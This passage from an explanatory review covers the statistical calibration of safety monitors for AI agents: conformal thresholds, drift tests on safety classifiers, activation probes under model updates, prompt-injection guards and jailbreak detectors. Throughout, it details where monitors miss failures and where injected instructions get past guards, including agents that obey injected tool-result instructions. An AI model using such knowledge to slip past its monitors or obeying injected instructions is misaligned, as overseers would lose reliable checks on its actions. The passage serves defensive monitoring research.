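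*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives a stricter rule for a team that wants assurance about its own threshold. For each candidate λ, the team computes an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate, then picks the largest λ whose bound is within the target. With 90% confidence and the same 99 runs, the threshold may flag at most one run. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 99 would contain at most one flagged run only 3.9% of the time, but at most two about 12% of the time, which exceeds the 10% that 90% confidence allows. Trying many values of λ doesn't reduce the confidence level. Because the false-alarm rate only rises with λ, the rule can pick a threshold that exceeds the target only if the bound fails at the point where the true rate crosses the target.

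The high-probability rule's extra assurance makes the monitor less sensitive. A threshold that flags one of 99 acceptable runs has an average false-alarm rate of 2%, so it catches fewer failures than a threshold set at the target rate would. More data narrows the gap between the two rules. With 999 acceptable runs, the average rule permits 49 flags and the high-probability rule permits about 40.

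### Comparison with a sequential test

Schirmer and colleagues compared both rules with E-valuator, the sequential test that Sadhuka and colleagues built. For each step number, E-valuator trains a classifier that takes the scores so far and estimates g_t, the probability that the run will succeed. If π is the overall share of successful runs, the running score is

M_t = (1 − g_t)/g_t × π/(1 − π).

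If 60% of runs succeed and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, M_t is 4 × 1.5 = 6. A history of scores like this one is six times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

If the classifiers were exactly right, M_t would be an e-process, and raising an alarm when it reached 20 would limit false alarms to 5%. Because they are only estimates, E-valuator normally takes the highest M_t from each successful calibration run and sets a high-probability threshold on those values. Schirmer and colleagues' stricter monitor does nearly the same with the lowest raw score. The main difference is that their monitor checks each score separately, while E-valuator uses the whole history. E-valuator also needs separate calibration data to train its classifiers. With its default settings and a 5% target, it needs at least 116 successful runs just to set the threshold, and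 with fewer it never raises an alarm.

The first comparison used MATH, a collection of mathematics problems of which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The monitors used scores from a process reward model, which is trained to judge each step of a solution. Both single-threshold monitors stayed within their false-alarm targets. On Mistral's solutions, E-valuator with the e-process threshold exceeded its targets of 5% and 10%, while the version with a calibrated threshold stayed within them. The calibrated version caught about as many wrong solutions as the stricter single threshold, and the average rule caught somewhat more than the stricter threshold.

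Schirmer and colleagues also tested the monitors on two collections of harmful material. The calibrated E-valuator caught the most failures in Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, in which testers try over several turns to make a model misbehave. The single thresholds caught the most in FineHarm, which consists of single replies. All the monitors kept false alarms within their targets on both collections.

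The clearest difference was in detection delay. On MATH, the single thresholds raised alarms about halfway through the wrong solutions they caught, and E-valuator raised them much later. The single thresholds were also faster on both collections of harmful material. But this measure leaves out the failures a monitor misses, so catching additional failures late can increase a monitor's average delay. If a monitor catches 50 of 100 failures, all at the halfway point, its average delay is 50%. A better monitor that catches the same 50 at the same point, and 20 more when the run is 95% complete, has an average delay of 63%.

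Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite. They tested, among other methods, a single threshold on the raw scores with high-probability calibration, which is very close to Schirmer and colleagues' stricter monitor. On their set of questions, it caught fewer than half as many failing runs as E-valuator and took 4.3 steps on average instead of 3.2. Its false-alarm rate also stayed far below the 40% target, probably because the monitoring model wrote its probabilities as text. Language models favour a few round numbers when they do this, and with many tied scores no threshold comes close to the target. This cannot explain the results on MATH, where Sadhuka and colleagues also used a process reward model and E-valuator was still faster. The two studies used different solvers, reward models and measures of delay, so a team would have to compare the methods on its own records, and the single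 threshold is easier to try first.

The quality of the scores probably matters more than the choice between these methods. On FineHarm, a detector trained on similar data let the monitors catch nearly every harmful reply. On the red-teaming conversations, the monitors used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and caught fewer than 80%. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the reward model with the probabilities that Mistral gave its own tokens, which required no extra computation. At a false-alarm target of 30%, the monitors then caught about half the wrong solutions, compared with more than 90% when they used the reward model.

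### Missed detections need their own calibration

A guaranteed limit on false alarms does not limit how many failures a monitor misses. If the monitor's scores contain no information about safety, failing runs set off the alarm as often as acceptable ones, so a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate misses 95% of failures.

Schirmer and colleagues show that the same procedure can limit misses instead. They calibrate on unacceptable runs and pick the smallest λ for which (m + 1)/(n + 1) is within the target, where m is the number of these n runs that the monitor misses. This kept missed detections within the target on MATH, but strict targets led to high false-alarm rates, especially for Claude. Schirmer and colleagues point out that Claude produces more correct solutions, but that alone should not raise the false-alarm rate, which is measured only among correct solutions. Claude's rare mistakes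 may be harder to spot, or their small number may have forced a very cautious calibration.

Sequential tests can also limit missed detections. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user of E-valuator can swap the two hypotheses to control missed detections instead of false alarms, although Schirmer and colleagues describe it as able to control only false alarms.

A team can also calibrate the threshold λ for both errors at once. The false-alarm target sets the highest permitted λ, the missed-detection target sets the lowest, and any value between them meets both targets. If the lowest permitted value is above the highest, no threshold meets both, and the team needs better scores or looser targets.

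The harder problem is finding failures to calibrate on. Anthropic had 52 real cases for auto mode, and a threshold with a 5% target miss rate could miss at most one of them. Planted failures are easier to collect, but they are exchangeable with real ones only if they are equally hard for the monitor to detect. Auto mode missed a far smaller share of planted commands than of out-of-scope actions in routine operations work, which suggests that planted and real failures often differ in how hard they are to detect.

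### Frozen thresholds on unfamiliar tools

All of these guarantees assume exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some kinds of distribution shift, but the basic rule still needs the assumption. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve any valid rule of this type, but only for new examples that are exchangeable with the calibration data. If the agent starts failing more often but its acceptable runs score as before, the false-alarm rate stays the same, because the calibration used only acceptable runs. The rate can rise to any level, however, if an update changes the agent's style and the scoring model assigns less confidence to acceptable runs.

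*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well frozen thresholds work under such changes. Its guard protects tool calls against prompt injection by checking each argument separately. An email that the agent has read may reasonably influence the text of a reply, but it should not decide who receives a payment. The guard scores each argument by how much more it resembles the untrusted material than it resembles the user's request. If the score is above a threshold, the guard restores a trusted value or blocks the argument. An argument is a violation if untrusted text has changed it against the user's wishes. The guarantee limits the share of arguments that are violations and get past the guard, so it concerns misses rather than false alarms.

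The guard sorts arguments into roles, such as targets (recipients and accounts), credentials, commands and ordinary content, and gives each role its own threshold and budget. With a single budget, harmless content can keep the overall violation rate low even when the guard often fails on the arguments that matter. Targets make up about 12% of all arguments in Rahman and colleagues' data. If a 1% budget covers all arguments and every violation involves a target, up to about 8% of targets (1%/0.12) can be violations. In one test with a 10% overall budget, violations that got through made up only 2.9% of all arguments, but they included every target that the attackers had tried to change.

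Separate thresholds require enough data for each role. The calibration rule requires at least 99 examples for a 1% budget, but no calibration set contained more than 22 credentials, so Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands. Because credentials are a small part of the pool, the pooled guarantee does not ensure that they stay within 1% on their own.

Rahman and colleagues created a shift using AgentDojo, a benchmark whose tasks involve banking, office work, Slack messages and travel. They calibrated on three of these areas and tested on the fourth, which has different tools and argument names. Testing six models on each area in turn gave 24 conditions. They set a budget of 2% of target arguments and kept the thresholds frozen.

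| Frozen threshold | Conditions within budget | Highest violation rate | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold for all roles | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| One conformal threshold for all roles | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |
| A fixed threshold for each role | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| A conformal threshold for each role | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |

Conformal calibration did not help when one threshold covered every role. Its guarantee no longer held once the tools changed, and even before that it had limited only the average over all arguments, not the rate for targets. Separating the roles helped much more. The perfect result in the last row was measured but is not guaranteed, and to achieve it, the guard interfered with 42.2% of harmless arguments. A guard this cautious has a wide margin to absorb a shift, but few users would tolerate it. The test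 was also partly easy, since attacks on one of the six models hardly ever succeeded even without a guard.

The budget can also become too loose when attacks are rarer in deployment than in testing. Attackers targeted about 91% of the target arguments in these tests. If they target only 1% in deployment, a guard that lets every attack through still meets a 2% budget. Rahman and colleagues suggest calibrating only on attacked arguments, so that the limit does not depend on how common attacks are.

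### When to recalibrate

The total variation distance between the old and new distributions gives an upper bound on violations, but the bound is too loose for a team to use in deciding when to act. Rahman and colleagues therefore tested when thresholds failed by adding increasing amounts of noise to the detector's scores. Fixed thresholds for each role exceeded the 2% budget once the distance reached about 0.41, where the bound would have allowed 43%. Their rule is to rescore recent traffic, estimate its distance from the calibration data, and recalibrate as that distance approaches the value at which the fixed threshold fails.

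The 0.41 figure is a poor guide for other systems because it comes from one detector and one artificial kind of noise. Even in this study, the correlation between the distance and the violation rate was only 0.10 under fixed thresholds for each role. In a related test that raised the noise in nine stages, those thresholds let through between 0.5% and 1.0% of violations at every stage, always within the budget. A team that adopts the rule should measure where its own guard fails.

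Recalibrating with new labels can restore the guarantee under the new conditions, but it doesn't fix a detector that no longer works. Rahman and colleagues tested attacks whose exact wording did not appear in the material the agent read. The detector, which looks for copied text, scored violations lower than harmless arguments more than half the time. A single threshold, left unchanged, let through 4.8% of violations on average and 60% in the worst case. After recalibration, the thresholds for each role let through less than 0.1%, but the guard interfered with 84% of harmless arguments.

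### Prediction sets for an agent with several stages

A guard can calibrate a list of possible answers instead of an alarm. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied agents that first sort network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, and then identify the variant of the attack. At each stage, a method called conformal prediction produces a prediction set, a list of labels that should include the right one with a chosen probability. The set contains each label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q, where q is calculated from labelled examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this is conformal risk control with a loss of 1 whenever the set omits the right label.

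Li wanted a guarantee for the whole trajectory, which counts as covered only if both sets contain the right label. If each stage errs at most 5% of the time, the chance of an error at either stage is at most 10%, however the errors are related. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the sets covered 92.7% of trajectories on average. The lowest coverage was 89.4%, which is below the 90% target but within ordinary sampling variation.

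Dividing the allowance in this way requires more calibration data for longer runs. An agent with 20 steps and a total allowance of 10% has 0.5% for each step, so each step needs at least 199 calibration examples. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor avoids the division by calibrating on the lowest score of the complete run. Li's method is for stages that separate suppliers have already calibrated, where nobody can see all the scores together.

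An audit of complete runs can sometimes prove a lower error rate than the 10% guaranteed without one, because the two stages may fail on the same inputs. The overall error rate is the sum of the two stages' rates minus the rate at which both fail. With audits of 397 runs on one dataset and 109 on the other, the average upper bound on the overall error rate was 12.4%, worse than the guarantee without an audit. With 3,500 and 1,376 runs, it fell to 8.6%.

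### Correct labels outside the prediction set

Li then took models trained and calibrated on traffic from one dataset and ran them on traffic from the other, without changing q. Li could test only the first stage, because the two datasets have different attack variants. The 12 tests covered six models in both directions, with 2,000 inputs per test. No prediction set in any of the tests contained the right label.

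In ten of the tests the models were right less than 30% of the time, so a collapse in coverage is unsurprising. But Gemma-2 9B and LLaMA-3 8B still ranked the right label first for 78% and 77% of inputs in one direction. Coverage can collapse even when accuracy is high, because it requires the right label's probability to reach a fixed level, while accuracy only requires that probability to be the highest. The level was set on the old traffic, where the models almost always gave their top label a probability near 100%. LLaMA's q was 0.0142, so a label needed a probability of at least 98.6% to enter the set. If the model gives the right label 80% on unfamiliar traffic, its answer is correct but the set is empty. In one test, Qwen-3 32B never gave the right label more than 86.6%, and the set required 98.8%.

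An empty set cannot contain the right answer, so a program can count empty sets as errors and warn of a problem without any labels. On traffic like the calibration data, at most 5% of the first stage's sets should be empty on average, since at most 5% should miss the right label. In the 12 tests, between 96% and 100% were empty. A betting test of the claim that the rate is at most 5% would detect this almost at once. If the test bets on a rate of 50%, each empty set multiplies the stake by ten, and two in a row are enough to pass the alarm level of 20.

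Alarms from Schirmer and colleagues' monitor are harder to interpret. They may become more frequent because the agent is failing more often or because the scoring model has become less reliable, and the team needs labels to find out which.

Empty sets were about as common when Gemma's accuracy was 78% as when it was 0.6%, so their frequency doesn't show how bad the agent's answers have become. A team can use them as a sign to recalibrate, but not to decide whether to rely on the agent's top answer in the meantime. If the agent passes every input with an empty set to the security staff, they will receive nearly all the traffic. The warning also depends on the model losing confidence. In the test with 0.6% accuracy, about 86 of the 2,000 sets were not empty, and every one of them was wrong. If a shift made a model confidently wrong about everything, coverage would again be zero, but no sets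 would be empty.

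## Safety classifiers when traffic or models change

Empty prediction sets can warn a team without labels, but most safety classifiers do not produce them. A typical classifier reads a prompt, a reply or a tool result and outputs only an estimated probability that the text is unsafe. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) studies whether a team can detect a change in traffic from these probabilities alone.

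### A drift test on a classifier's scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how far apart two samples of scores are. For any score x, let F(x) be the share of old scores at or below x, and G(x) the share of recent scores at or below x. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|.

The statistic D is 0 when the old and recent scores have identical distributions and 1 when every score in one sample is below every score in the other. The monitor records the old scores once, as a frozen reference. If it updated the reference as traffic changed, a slow drift would change both samples together and D would stay small. The recent scores come from a sliding window, which adds each new score and drops the oldest.

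Suppose the reference holds 100 scores from harmless prompts, 90 of them below 0.2, and the window also holds 100. Then the traffic changes, and every new prompt scores above 0.2. After 33 new prompts, the window still contains 67 old ones, about 60 of them below 0.2. The fraction of scores below 0.2 is now 0.90 in the reference and about 0.60 in the window, a gap of about 0.30. In one of Leong's tests with windows of this size, the alarm threshold was 0.292, so the alarm would go off at about this point.

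Textbook thresholds for D assume a single comparison, but this monitor makes one at every step. Leong therefore ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those values. This limits false alarms on streams of similar length, but unlike an anytime-valid test, it provides no guarantee for longer ones. The threshold is also noisy, because with 50 streams it depends almost entirely on the two highest values.

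The benchmark covers two small text classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two language models trained as guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections: paraphrased harmful requests, prompts in Singlish, long prompts containing a harmful passage, public jailbreaks, and harmful requests with an optimised string of characters attached. With 20 random seeds and two window sizes, this gave 800 runs.

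A run counted as a success only if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and stayed quiet on a matching stream without a change. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 runs (86.8%). The other 106 runs had false alarms, either before the change or on the matching stream. The monitor never missed a change. With a window of 100, it took an average of 39.7 steps to raise the alarm in successful runs.

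The delay varied a lot with the classifier and the type of shift. Detecting the Singlish prompts took 94 steps with Llama Guard's scores and 32 with DeBERTa's, while detecting the attached strings took 28 with Llama Guard's and 37 with DeBERTa's. A team therefore can't assume a delay measured on one classifier applies to another.

### Changed scores and lost accuracy

Leong points out that the benchmark tests whether the monitor detects a change in scores, not a loss of accuracy. Before the change every prompt was harmless, and afterwards most were harmful. A perfect classifier would set off the alarm by correctly giving the new prompts much higher scores. A classifier that gave harmful prompts the same low scores as harmless ones would miss them all and trigger no alarm. The long prompts unintentionally illustrate the problem, because the software cut every text at 1,000 characters. This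 left only harmless filler in 200 of the 300, and the monitor still detected the change.

A shift may also affect only part of the traffic. In the example above, if a fifth of new prompts came from the shifted group, the gap would settle at around 0.18 and usually stay below the threshold. In a simulation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor needed at least 20% of the traffic to shift to detect the change 80% of the time, with an average delay of 365 steps. CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time, could detect a shift in 4% of the traffic but took about 930 steps.

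Ordinary harmless traffic is also more varied than a single test collection. Leong tested DeBERTa's monitor on a mixture of harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, and recalibrating on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%. Leong had removed prompts that DeBERTa scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing, so real traffic of this kind would differ from the old reference even more. CUSUM raised false alarms almost everywhere in one run on the mixture but was hardly affected in another, so its advantage with small shifts may not hold in practice.

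When both methods had the same 500 reference scores, the betting test took 35.7 steps on average to detect a shift, compared with 27.5 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor. An earlier version of the paper had found that betting was better at detecting weak shifts, but Leong traced that advantage to the betting test's larger reference sample.

### Reweighting the old calibration data

After an alarm, a team needs new thresholds, but collecting new labels takes time. The team can instead reweight its old labelled calibration examples to resemble the new traffic. If one kind of prompt made up 10% of the old traffic and makes up 30% of the new, each example of that kind counts three times, a factor called the density ratio. If the ratios are exact and the same prompt would still get the same label, reweighting restores a conformal guarantee.

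The ratios have to be estimated, usually from embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a model uses to represent texts. Leong trained a logistic regression to tell old prompts from new ones by their embeddings, then converted its probabilities into ratios. Reweighting with these ratios was meant to keep coverage, the share of prediction sets that contain the right label, at 90%. When the traffic changed to paraphrased harmful requests, DeBERTa's coverage fell from 91% to 39.5%, and reweighting raised it to 78.5%. Llama Guard's coverage fell from 89% to 17.5%, and reweighting raised it only to 19%. The method failed in the same way for ShieldGemma and Text-Moderation.

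This happened because the regression separated old and new prompts perfectly. Llama Guard's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, and there were only 300 calibration examples. With so many more dimensions than examples, a regression can separate almost any two groups, even if they differ only by chance. It then gives every old example a ratio near zero, as if none of them could have come from the new traffic. Leong's program kept ratios between 0.1 and 10, so every calibration example received the same weight of 0.1, which left the calibration almost unchanged.

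Leong checked this explanation on Text-Moderation by splitting harmless prompts at random into two groups. The regression distinguished the groups with 94% accuracy on the prompts used to train it but did little better than guessing on other prompts. DeBERTa has embeddings of the same size and did not show the problem, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation.

The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, would not have revealed the failure. It is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight on each example, and it falls when a few examples carry most of the weight, so a high value is normally reassuring. Here all the weights were equal, so reweighting did nothing, but the effective sample size was at its maximum of 300.

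Leong then used principal component analysis to compress the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they varied most. On public jailbreaks, this raised Llama Guard's coverage from 55.5% to 88.5% and ShieldGemma's from 69% to 89.5%. With 64 dimensions the method failed again for ShieldGemma, and with 128 it failed for both. Leong measured the recovery only on this shift. The calibration examples were all harmless and the new prompts all harmful, so there were no harmful examples to give more weight to. The better coverage therefore does not show that the guarantee had returned. A team that inspects the weights can use reweighting as a stopgap, but it still needs new labels.

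### Monitors that return no score

A monitor built on a reasoning model can fail to produce a score if its output limit is too low, because the model writes hidden reasoning before it answers and that reasoning counts towards the limit. Leong asked three such models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rate the risk of 100 prompts from 0 to 1. With a limit of 16 tokens, which is plenty for a number, each model used all 16 on reasoning and returned an empty reply every time. With 500 tokens, each returned at least 99 valid scores, and those scores perfectly separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

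The effect of an empty reply depends on the software around the monitor. Leong's program at first read it as a score of 1.0, so 12 of 31 models appeared to rate every prompt as dangerous, and Leong suspected their training. A program that read it as 0 would let those prompts through. Claude Code's guard blocks an action if the verdict is missing, which is the safer failure.

A somewhat higher token limit can be more dangerous because a quick test may not reveal the problem. To return a valid score half the time, o3 needed 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts and 117 for harmful prompts with a string of characters attached. At a limit of 80, Leong's fitted curve implies valid scores for more than 99% of the harmless prompts, but only 13% of the harmful prompts received a valid score. The experiment cannot show whether harmfulness or length caused the difference. A team that switches an existing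 guard to a reasoning model without raising the limit could pass a test on easy prompts, then lose most of the scores for prompts like these harmful ones. The team could detect the fault without labels by counting empty replies.

### Classifiers built on a model's internal state

Some monitors read the internal state of the agent's own model instead of its text. Each layer of a language model turns the text into a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. It usually multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results. Probes add little computation because the model has already produced the activations. But when the developer updates the model, the same activations may represent something different, while the probe's weights do not change.

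Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe example scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the embeddings of two Qwen models. To imitate a model update, they added random noise to the embeddings and left the classifiers unchanged. The AUROC fell from between 85% and 90% to about 50%, but average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%. The classifiers were more than 80% confident in 72% of their wrong answers. Confidence depends only on the size of a classifier's total, and noise can change the total's sign, and so the label, without making it smaller. A team that tracked average confidence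 would therefore have had little warning.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise that caused this collapse as tiny, equivalent to turning each embedding by about 1°, but their formula suggests a turn of about 31°. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, so the noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding. They also warn in an appendix that real updates may change embeddings differently.

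Real updates did less damage in Duan (2026), *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, which tested frozen probes on two open-weight models. Quantisation lowered a probe's AUROC by at least 5 points in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43–54% of cases but left only 14% of probes below 70% AUROC. The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Probes for personal information lost at least 5 points in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

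Probes that Duan retrained on the new activations recovered most of the lost performance, so the new activations still contained the information, but in a different form. Duan also tested a repair that uses fewer resources than retraining. It runs the same unlabelled texts through both versions of the model and uses the paired activations to realign the new ones with the old. Each of the 111 damaged probes on which Duan tried this repair either regained at least half of its lost AUROC or rose above 70%.

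Even after a probe's ranking of prompts is repaired, its threshold can be wrong. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then froze both the probe and the threshold and tested them on 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 main tests and fell by at least half in one. The AUROC, which measures ranking quality, changed by no more than 0.6 points in any of these 11 tests.

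If an update raises every score by the same amount, a fixed threshold flags more harmless prompts, but the AUROC stays the same. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed. A threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If the update raises all scores by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 15%. The AUROC doesn't change because harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones as often as before.

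Duan's kind of repair does not reliably correct this. When Shire and Kim realigned the activations with one common method, the false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a second method, it was that far off in 13. Resetting the threshold worked much better. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose a new threshold from the scores, which brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. This needs no new labels, because the team already knows the prompts are harmless.

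Shire and Kim also tested checks for detecting when the threshold had gone wrong. The best one estimated the new false-alarm rate from the average and spread of the stored prompts' scores. It flagged 92% of the damaged cases and cleared 90% of the undamaged ones. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same scores cleared only 54% of the undamaged cases, because it reacts to any change in the scores, and a rule based on AUROC flagged only 2% of the damaged cases. A team that can rescore its stored prompts might as well reset the threshold after every update. It still has to test on harmful examples to learn how many the new threshold catches.

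### From a good ranking to a usable alarm

A monitor can rank runs well overall and still miss every harmful run when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose that 6 of 100 harmless runs score higher than every harmful run, and the other 94 score lower than all of them. A harmful run then outranks a harmless one 94% of the time, so the AUROC is 94%. But a threshold that flags at most 5 of the 100 harmless runs must be above every harmful run's score, so it catches no harmful runs.

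*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar problem. Its monitors read an agent's activations just after the agent received a tool result containing an injected instruction, and predicted whether it would carry out the instruction. The agent made ten attempts at each task, which Gao counted as one case. One monitor had an AUROC of 92%, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the injection at least once. The monitor that Gao had chosen in advance as the main one had a false alarm rate of 18.7% at a threshold set for 10%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate this high would have been about 0.2%.

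Gao grouped the attempts because a user or reviewer experiences false alarms per task, and a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent attempts. A team that calibrates on single attempts but interrupts whole tasks will exceed its target false-alarm rate even if neither the traffic nor the model changes.

Setting a low false-alarm rate also takes many independent harmless cases. The most cautious finite threshold is the highest score among the harmless calibration cases, which flags none of them. With that threshold, 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% takes 59 cases, and at most 1% takes 299, by the same calculation as for a test that finds no failures. Conformal guarantees, which hold only on average, require 19 and 99 cases. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent cases, so thousands of recorded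 steps may contain too few.

In Gao's test on web tasks, the monitor had an AUROC of 87% but only 23 independent harmless calibration cases. Even a 10% false-alarm rate requires 29, so the monitor had no threshold. Its false-alarm rate was zero only because it never raised an alarm.

More calibration data can better justify a monitor's threshold without helping the monitor catch more. For a monitor that predicts when a model will refuse a request, Gao had 372 harmless calibration cases and an AUROC of 93%. At the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 72% of refusals. Gao then trained a version to rank well where the false-alarm rate is below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 93.4% to 91.8%, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This experiment was exploratory, and a similar attempt at 5% made detection worse, but it shows that a monitor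 with a higher AUROC can catch fewer refusals and raise more false alarms at a given threshold.

The harmless prompts used to set a detector's threshold also have to resemble real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions, then measured the false alarm rate on prompts from real users. For one detector, MTK, it was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. Recalibrating the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the rate back to about 5%, but for Llama 2 it also cut the average detection rate across 12 kinds of attack from 96.5% to 57%.

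When scores are close together, a small error in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. For one kind of attack on Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 94%. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate, none of the detectors that read a model's internal state caught more than 42% of attacks on average.

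### Moving a monitor to another model

If a company replaces the agent's model with an unrelated one, the old probe usually does not work on the new model's activations. The two models' activation vectors may differ in length, and even when the lengths match, the positions have different meanings. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved a probe directly between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, whose activations have the same size, and it did no better than chance.

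Their method describes each text by its relation to a fixed set of 300 to 600 example texts, called anchors, which both models process. For each new text, it measures the angle between the text's activations and those of each anchor, and the probe takes the list of angles as input. The first angle always refers to the first anchor, whichever model produced the activations. A probe trained on one model can therefore work on another without labels from the new model, provided that both models place similar texts close together.

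Probes moved to another model kept, on average, at least 85% of the amount by which their AUROC exceeded chance in each group of tasks. For safety monitoring, the AUROC fell from 94.9% to 86.4% on one dataset and from 87.5% to 83.6% on another. Probes could also transfer between models of very different sizes. On a set of general-knowledge questions, a probe trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of 94.8% on a 70-billion-parameter one, compared with 96% for a probe trained on the larger model.

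Results were less consistent on model families that Bakker and Louizos had not used when developing the probes. The safety probes had AUROCs between 57.5% and 87.6%, although the lowest figures are uncertain because these models produced few unsafe replies. A probe that predicts whether a solution to a mathematics problem will be correct did little better than chance on GPT-OSS-20B, at 52.4%. A new probe trained on that model reached about 78%, so the information was present but the old probe did not extract it. A team without labels from the new model would have no direct way to notice that the old probe was failing.

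The transferred probes also lost more of their detection rate at a 10% false-alarm rate than their AUROCs suggest. Ordinary updates to a single model can multiply the false-alarm rate by 15, so a team should not expect a threshold to still work on a different model. Anchors can save most of the work of training a new probe, but the team would still need harmless runs on the new model to set the threshold and harmful ones to test it.

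### Estimating a guard's accuracy without reading the traffic

A company may be unable to collect such labels because privacy rules forbid anyone to read the traffic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes using a second model to judge whether each of the guard's decisions was correct. The second model is trained on public, labelled data and then run on the private traffic without anyone reading it. In a stricter version, it receives only a string of ones and zeros for each text, made by converting the text's embedding to binary and adding noise.

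Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft tested the method on 13 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, leaving out one at a time to imitate unfamiliar traffic. The three guards they studied had average accuracies of about 58%, 68% and 69%, so a second model that always assumed the guard was right would be correct equally often. The best second model, GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples, correctly judged whether the guard was right for 84%, 79% and 83% of decisions.

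These gains mostly show that GPT-5.4 is better at this task than three much smaller guards. A guard's decision is either safe or unsafe, so identifying a wrong decision also identifies the right one. Reversing the decisions that GPT-5.4 judged to be wrong would give an accuracy of 79–84%. A company could run GPT-5.4 on a sample of traffic if running it on everything costs too much, but it would learn little about errors that GPT-5.4 and the guard both make.

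CorrectGuard works less well for measuring a guard's overall accuracy. In principle, a team could estimate that accuracy by averaging the second model's probabilities that each decision was correct. GPT-5.4 did not provide such probabilities. Within groups of decisions that had similar probabilities, those from the other models differed from the true accuracy by 21 to 35 percentage points on average. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in an overall average, but without labels the team cannot tell whether they have.

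The probabilities were more useful for ranking decisions. The best model for each guard could keep the 24% to 36% of decisions it rated most likely to be correct, depending on the guard, with an error rate of at most 10%. The company could then send the rest to a stronger automated check. With fingerprints instead of text, the models could keep 14% of decisions for one guard and less than 2% for the other two at that error rate. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the method is suited to choosing which decisions need another check, and that teams should not read its probabilities as estimates of accuracy in production.

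## Comparing an agent's actions with a learned model of its behaviour

Most of the monitors described so far score a model's text or activations. A team can also record an agent's actions, learn which situations usually lead to which, and use this to predict trouble several steps ahead. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that intervenes when past runs suggest that the agent's current situation is too likely to lead to an unsafe one.

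### From past runs to a predicted risk

One example is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Someone who knows the job writes a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for ten minutes. The answers at any moment form a symbolic state, and a run becomes a sequence of these states. Three questions give at most eight states. In the unsafe state, the stove is on and the agent has been away too long.

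ProbGuard then counts how often each state followed each other state in past runs. In the example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on at the next step 31 times, so the estimated probability of this transition is 31/184, or about 17%. ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every physically possible transition so that those missing from the sample don't get a probability of zero. The resulting table of probabilities defines a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

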